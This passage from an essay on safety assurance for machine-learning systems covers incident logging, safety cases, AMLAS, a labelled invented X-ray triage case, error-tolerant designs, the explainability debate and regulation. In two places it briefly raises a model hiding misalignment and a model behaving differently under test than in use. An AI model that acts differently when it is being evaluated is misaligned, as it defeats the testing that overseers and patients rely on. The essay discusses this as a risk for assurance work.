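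A complete reference would have to state what the model should do, and how, across its whole operating domain. This is close to the global description sought in ML09. Without such a reference, a built-in test can check only the cases and properties that engineers thought to write down. The University of York's *Identifying machine learning deviations*, a guidance page on how learned components can go wrong in operation, states the objective, but its practical guidance is listed as "To be determined".

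### What to record for an investigation

When a check fails or someone is harmed, investigators need to reconstruct what the model did. Ashmore and colleagues say that an operator should record at least the model's inputs, and its internal state if that changes during use. In the aircraft system ACAS Xu, for example, the previous advisory helps determine which network runs next, so an investigator could not explain a turn from the sensor readings alone. The system has to record continuously because nobody knows when an accident will happen, and the records must survive a crash and resist tampering.

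Anthropic's infrastructure bugs show that inputs may not be enough. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next, and the compiler bug could come and go depending on whether the engineers had switched on their debugging tools. An operator of a language model should therefore also record:

- the output itself, since a rerun may not reproduce it
- the version of the model and the hash of its parameters
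- the instructions and earlier conversation that the model actually received, which would have exposed the missing reasoning in Claude Code
- the server, its hardware and software versions, and the settings used to choose each word
- any actions the model took through other software, and the results.

A hospital should also record whether anyone saw the alert and what they did next. Otherwise an investigator cannot tell a false alarm from a correct warning that led to successful treatment.

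The pneumonia score's 46 inputs take up little space, but complete records of conversations are large and often private. Anthropic's privacy controls limited its engineers' access to users' conversations, which protected users but slowed the search for the bugs. Deciding what to record, how often and how long to keep it is an open challenge, according to Ashmore and colleagues. A reasonable compromise is to keep the technical details of every request and seal the conversation itself, so that investigators can open it only after an incident or with the user's permission.

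## Deciding whether the evidence justifies deployment

An evaluator may have test results, a few proofs, some plots and a monitoring plan. Each supports a different claim and depends on its own assumptions, so someone has to judge whether together they justify deployment. Safety engineers make this judgement with an *assurance argument*, a structured case that links a claim of fitness or safety to the evidence for it. When the claim is about safety, they usually call it a safety case.

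The argument starts from a top claim, such as "this software is safe to use for sorting X-rays in this emergency department". Engineers divide it into sub-claims until evidence can support each one directly. They also write down their assumptions, for example that the hospital will keep the same X-ray machines. Then they look for *defeaters*, doubts that would break the argument if true. A defeater can undermine the evidence (the doctors who labelled the test images made mistakes), the step from the evidence to the claim (the images came from another hospital) or the claim itself (the software has already missed a dying patient). The engineers must either remove each defeater or state that they accept it. A reviewer can find the weakest step in an argument laid out like this, which is very hard to do with a folder of test reports, but the argument can still be wrong. Anthropic's argument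 that hidden misalignment is unlikely has the same general form.

### The six stages of AMLAS

*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) sets out a method for building a safety case for a learned component. Each of the method's six stages produces one part of the safety argument.

1. *Scoping.* Engineers start from the hazards of the whole system and work out which safety requirements fall on the learned component. If a clinician checks every output, the component carries less of the burden.
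2. *Requirements.* They turn these into requirements on measurable outputs. "Identify pedestrians at the crossing" becomes, in part, a rule that the box drawn around a pedestrian may be at most 10 percent too large in any dimension.
3. *Data.* They check that the data are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. For a model that reads 43 road signs at seven times of day, in seven kinds of weather and at eight levels of obstruction, there are 16,856 combinations, and the engineers have to justify any gaps.
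4. *Learning.* Developers record why they chose this type of model and these settings.
5. *Verification.* People who are independent of the developers check every safety requirement by testing, proof or both. They keep their test data secret from the developers.
6. *Deployment.* Engineers install the model, test the whole system in realistic scenarios and monitor whether their assumptions still hold.

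The whole argument assumes that the wider system's safety requirements are right, which AMLAS leaves the rest of the safety case to show. SACE, later guidance from York, covers that system.

A team can complete all six stages without an account of the model's global behaviour. Hawkins and colleagues treat interpretability as an optional requirement, to include only when it has a clear link to safety. Verification consists of tests and proofs, although a team may add other methods. The lack of a global account causes the most trouble in the last stage, where engineers have to predict the model's errors, design the system to cope with them, and justify their belief that their list of errors is sufficient. A true global account would supply that list. Without one, engineers can justify their belief only by showing how thoroughly they searched for errors.

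### A safety argument that uses explanations

Jia, McDermid and colleagues built part of a safety argument for a real network in *The Role of Explainability in Assuring Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2022), using explanations as some of the evidence. The network predicts from 25 inputs whether an intensive-care patient will be ready to come off a ventilator in the next hour. Doctors who remove the breathing tube too early may have to put it back urgently, and leaving it in too long risks pneumonia. The network's AUROC was 0.92, against 0.83 for logistic regression, so the team accepted an unreadable model and tried to compensate with explanations.

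The most useful explanation came during training. The researchers trained one version of the model with patients who had needed the tube again within 48 hours of its removal, and one without them. The two versions differed only slightly in accuracy. But on one test patient where they disagreed, the version trained with the failed removals wrongly predicted that the patient was ready. The researchers then estimated how much each training record had influenced that prediction. Three of the 15 most harmful records were failed removals, so the researchers excluded such patients from training. Accuracy scores alone would have given them little reason to do so, although one patient is weak evidence for the choice.

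Jia and colleagues averaged each input's importance to the finished network over the whole dataset. Sedation was the most important input, while age, gender and ethnicity had almost no importance. This matched what clinicians expected, although averages can hide rare effects. To test robustness, they used a program to search for changes to one patient's record that would reverse the prediction. The three changed records they report each differ from the original in at least five inputs. They treat five as the minimum, but the program is not guaranteed to find the smallest change, and they accept that one patient is not enough. They state that their evidence does not justify using the network on patients, and that clinical trials will often be necessary.

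### An invented example: sorting chest X-rays

The following case and its numbers are invented. Radiologists at a hospital read every chest X-ray within an hour, in order of arrival. The hospital wants to use a network that flags X-rays showing a large lung collapse, so that radiologists can read the flagged images at once and leave the others for up to six hours. A large collapse can kill, so one that the network misses must not wait that long.

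The top claim is that the new queue is at least as safe as the old one. An evaluator divides it into one claim of each kind and tests the network on 1,200 archived X-rays that show a large collapse.

| Claim | Evidence | Gap | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Rate:* the network misses fewer than 5 in 100 large collapses | It missed 36 of 1,200, or 3 percent. With 95 percent confidence, the true rate is below about 4 percent | 700 of the patients were already receiving treatment | Recalculate for untreated patients |
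| *Universal:* turning an image by up to 15 degrees never removes a flag | None of the 1,164 flagged images lost its flag in any of 30 turned copies | There is no proof, and up to 1 in 388 such images could still lose its flag | Accept as a rate claim only |
| *Shape:* the score never falls as the collapse grows | Software enlarged the collapse in 200 images. The score fell in 4, but never below the alert threshold | The claim is false, and drawn collapses may not resemble real ones | Require only that a flag never disappears as the collapse grows |
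| *Mechanism:* the network does not use chest drains as a cue | Software erased the drain from 200 flagged images, and 30 lost their flag | The claim is false, and there may be other cues that nobody has tested | Refuse the six-hour queue |

The bound for the rotation test counts the 1,164 original images, not their 34,920 copies.

A chest drain is a tube that doctors insert to treat a collapsed lung, so the network was partly detecting earlier treatment. It missed 4 of the 700 patients with a drain and 32 (6.4 percent) of the 500 without one. The untreated patients need a fast reading, and the network's miss rate for them exceeds the limit. The rate claim had looked safe only because the archive contained so many treated patients.

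The evaluator rejects the six-hour queue but allows restricted use. Radiologists may read flagged images first, but a timer moves any image to the front after 45 minutes, so somebody still reads it within the hour. The network may process only X-rays of adults, taken on the machines that supplied the test images. A missed collapse then waits no longer than it could today, and radiologists can see about 94 percent of untreated collapses sooner.

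The main remaining defeater is the possibility that the network relies on another misleading cue that nobody has thought of. Someone could die as a result with the six-hour queue, but with the timer the hospital would mostly lose some of the benefit of buying the network, so the evaluator can reasonably accept the doubt.

### Systems that tolerate wrong outputs

The timer protects patients even when the network is wrong, provided there are enough radiologists. If the network flagged a third of all images, they would fill the front of the queue, and the timer would only change the order of the backlog. Hawkins and colleagues require some protection of this kind in every system, so that the errors engineers have predicted do not make it unsafe. Salay and Czarnecki recommend it when a team cannot develop a learned component rigorously enough to trust it alone.

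A team can *narrow the use* of a system to the conditions in which it has been verified. If engineers have verified a pedestrian detector only in daylight, the car can use a light sensor to hand control back to the driver at dusk. This fails if the driver is not ready to take over. It also fails when nobody can measure the relevant condition. A hospital can exclude children by date of birth, but it cannot filter out cases with misleading cues it does not know about.

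A *simple checker* is a conventional program that can overrule the model. In a safety envelope, as Salay and Czarnecki call it, ordinary obstacle detection keeps the car from hitting things, and the learned pedestrian detector can only improve how the car drives within those limits. This approach works only if a conventional program can meet the safety requirement. No simple program can recognise a collapsed lung, so the hospital's timer checks the waiting time instead.

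A *fallback channel* takes over when the model's confidence is low. In one of Salay and Czarnecki's examples, the car treats anything under eight feet tall as a pedestrian whenever the learned detector has low confidence. That rule would make the car far too cautious if it always applied. The fallback never takes over when the model is wrong with high confidence. Salay and Czarnecki also warn that a common measure of confidence, the distance from the model's decision boundary, becomes less reliable for rare inputs, which are where a fallback is most likely to be needed.

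Repetition can also correct errors. Hawkins and colleagues describe a car that decides whether a pedestrian is present by majority vote over several camera frames. If the detector is right in 80 percent of frames and its errors are independent, a majority of five frames is right 94 percent of the time. But if a dark coat hides a pedestrian in one frame, it will probably hide them in the next four, and the majority will be wrong too.

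Human review is the most common protection in medicine, and it is easy to overrate. Hawkins and colleagues tell engineers to allow for automation bias, people's tendency to defer to a machine. Explanations may make this worse. According to *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?*, clinicians seem less able to notice and correct a model's major errors when the model emphasises explainability. But *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* argues that even approximate explanations can make clinicians and AI more accurate as a team. Both could be true if explanations help with ordinary cases but make clinicians less alert to gross errors. An argument that relies on reviewers therefore needs a measurement of how many of this model's errors they catch under working conditions. If they catch 80 percent on a quiet morning and 40 percent on a busy night, the argument has to hold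 at 40 percent.

### Whether a deployer has to understand the model

The evaluator discovered the problem with chest drains by asking how the network worked. A sceptic could reply that a better test, limited to untreated patients, would have revealed the same fault without examining the network's mechanisms. Writers on medical AI have argued about this for years.

Those who think outcome evidence is enough often compare models to drugs such as paracetamol, which doctors routinely prescribe without fully understanding how it works. In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) argue that existing explanation methods are unlikely to build trust, provide transparency or reduce bias in decisions about individual patients. They recommend rigorous validation inside and outside the hospital that developed the model, and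 they warn against making explainability a requirement.

*On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* quotes a bolder version of the argument, that careful testing is often more reliable than the theories meant to explain its results. Medical history gives this some support. Researchers had good theoretical reasons to expect beta-carotene to protect people at high risk of lung cancer, but they stopped a large trial of beta-carotene and vitamin A early because the people taking the supplements were getting more cancer and dying more often. A hospital should be equally wary of trusting a network just because its most important inputs make clinical sense.

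The same review also notes a weakness in the comparison with drugs. People often assume that a drug's effects will carry over from a trial to ordinary use, but a model can do badly at another hospital in the same city. A drug also stays the same from year to year, while developers update their models. Drug trials leave people out too, though, and regulators respond by approving each drug for stated conditions and watching for side effects. The analogy therefore supports approving a model for a stated use and testing it again at each new hospital and after each update. Many models lack such evidence. *Beyond the Black Box*, a review of AI in neurosurgery, reports that only 16.7 percent of studies of AI for blood vessels in the brain validated their models on independent data.

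Jia and colleagues hold that good performance is necessary but not sufficient for safety. McDermid, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial intelligence explainability*, add that autonomous systems take over decisions from people, and that showing how a system decides is one way to gain confidence in handing those decisions over. They suggest that regulators could use global explanations before deployment to check whether a system is fit for purpose.

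The best argument for inspecting a model as well as measuring its outcomes is that outcome data cannot show how it performs under conditions that have not yet occurred, such as asthmatic pneumonia patients going without intensive care. Defenders of outcome evidence can rightly point out that nobody had validated the pneumonia model for choosing whom to send home, but that validation would have required sending patients home on the model's advice and counting the deaths. Doctors found the problem without harming anyone by reading the model's rule that asthma lowered the risk of death.

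Explanations are also a limited guide to unseen conditions, because importance scores like those for the ventilator network come from existing records. But an explanation can reveal a cue that a person can reason about. A doctor who learns that a network relies on chest drains can predict, before anyone has tested it, that it will do worse on untreated patients.

This only works if the explanation is true of the model. Salay and Czarnecki therefore accept *introspective* explanations, which describe the model's actual reasoning, as a basis for assurance. They reject *justifications*, which are learned descriptions of how a person might defend the same answer. Such a justification could be a fluent paragraph about lung anatomy even if the network had used the drain. Some explanations produced after training could still be acceptable, but current methods meet this standard only for parts of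 a large network. McDermid and colleagues note that even with a true explanation, people still have to judge whether the model *should* work that way.

*To explain or not to explain?* identifies a third position, which Rudin also holds, that only readable models will deliver the benefits people expect from explanations. It also argues that nobody would have a valid reason to leave out sound and easily understood explanations of a complex model if they were available. That seems right, but it doesn't settle what to do when they are not available.

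Whether outcome evidence is enough should depend on the use. It can be enough when the cases in use resemble the tested ones, failures are common enough to count and are noticed quickly, and the harm from the first few is tolerable. The restricted X-ray queue comes close to meeting these conditions, because radiologists read every image within the hour and can record what the network missed. Outcome evidence is not enough when a single rare failure would be catastrophic, or when a model might behave differently under test. But no existing method provides a global account of a large network, so for now anyone who insists on understanding the model in those cases has to choose a readable one, build a system that tolerates the errors, or refuse to deploy.

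### What authorities require

European and American authorities require some kinds of explanation and extensive evidence about performance, but none of the rules below requires a global account of a model.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency comes closest to requiring applicants to describe how a model responds over its whole range of use, though it does not require this. Its 2024 concept paper on machine learning is non-binding guidance for systems that assist people or work alongside them. The agency asks applicants for evidence about their data, training and verification, including limits on how much worse the model may perform on new data. It also asks them to work out what explanations different people need. Engineers, certifiers and accident investigators need to understand how the system produced its results, while pilots need information they can use during a flight.

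In the United States, a federal regulation covers software that sorts medical images by urgency. The maker must describe the algorithm's inputs, outputs, main components and limitations, and must show by testing that the sorting works. The test set must include enough cases from each important group to give a separate estimate for that group, including groups defined by imaging equipment and by clinical factors that could distort the result. A chest drain is such a factor, so testing under this rule could have exposed the fault in the invented network if someone had recognised the drain as important. Draft guidance that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published in January 2025 also focuses on performance in different groups, known limitations and monitoring after release.

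American regulators take some interest in whether a model's reasoning makes sense. Jia and colleagues drew on documents from the FDA and an international forum of device regulators for their sub-claim that evidence must link the output to the medical condition. Some software that advises clinicians is also exempt from being classed as a medical device if, among other conditions, the clinicians can independently review the basis for its recommendations. This condition calls for a local explanation. Software that analyses medical images does not qualify for the exemption.

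The EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for the organisations that use them to interpret the output and act on it appropriately. The people who oversee such a system must be able to understand its relevant capacities and limitations, guard against automation bias and override the system. The provider's technical documentation must describe the system's general logic and main design choices. A very strict reading of "capacities and limitations" might require a global account of the system's behaviour, but a provider can more plausibly comply with measured accuracy, known failure conditions and clear instructions. The Act also gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions that significantly affect them, but this right concerns individual cases.

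A 2026 amendment postponed the duties on high-risk systems to December 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists, such as hiring and credit scoring, and to August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers.
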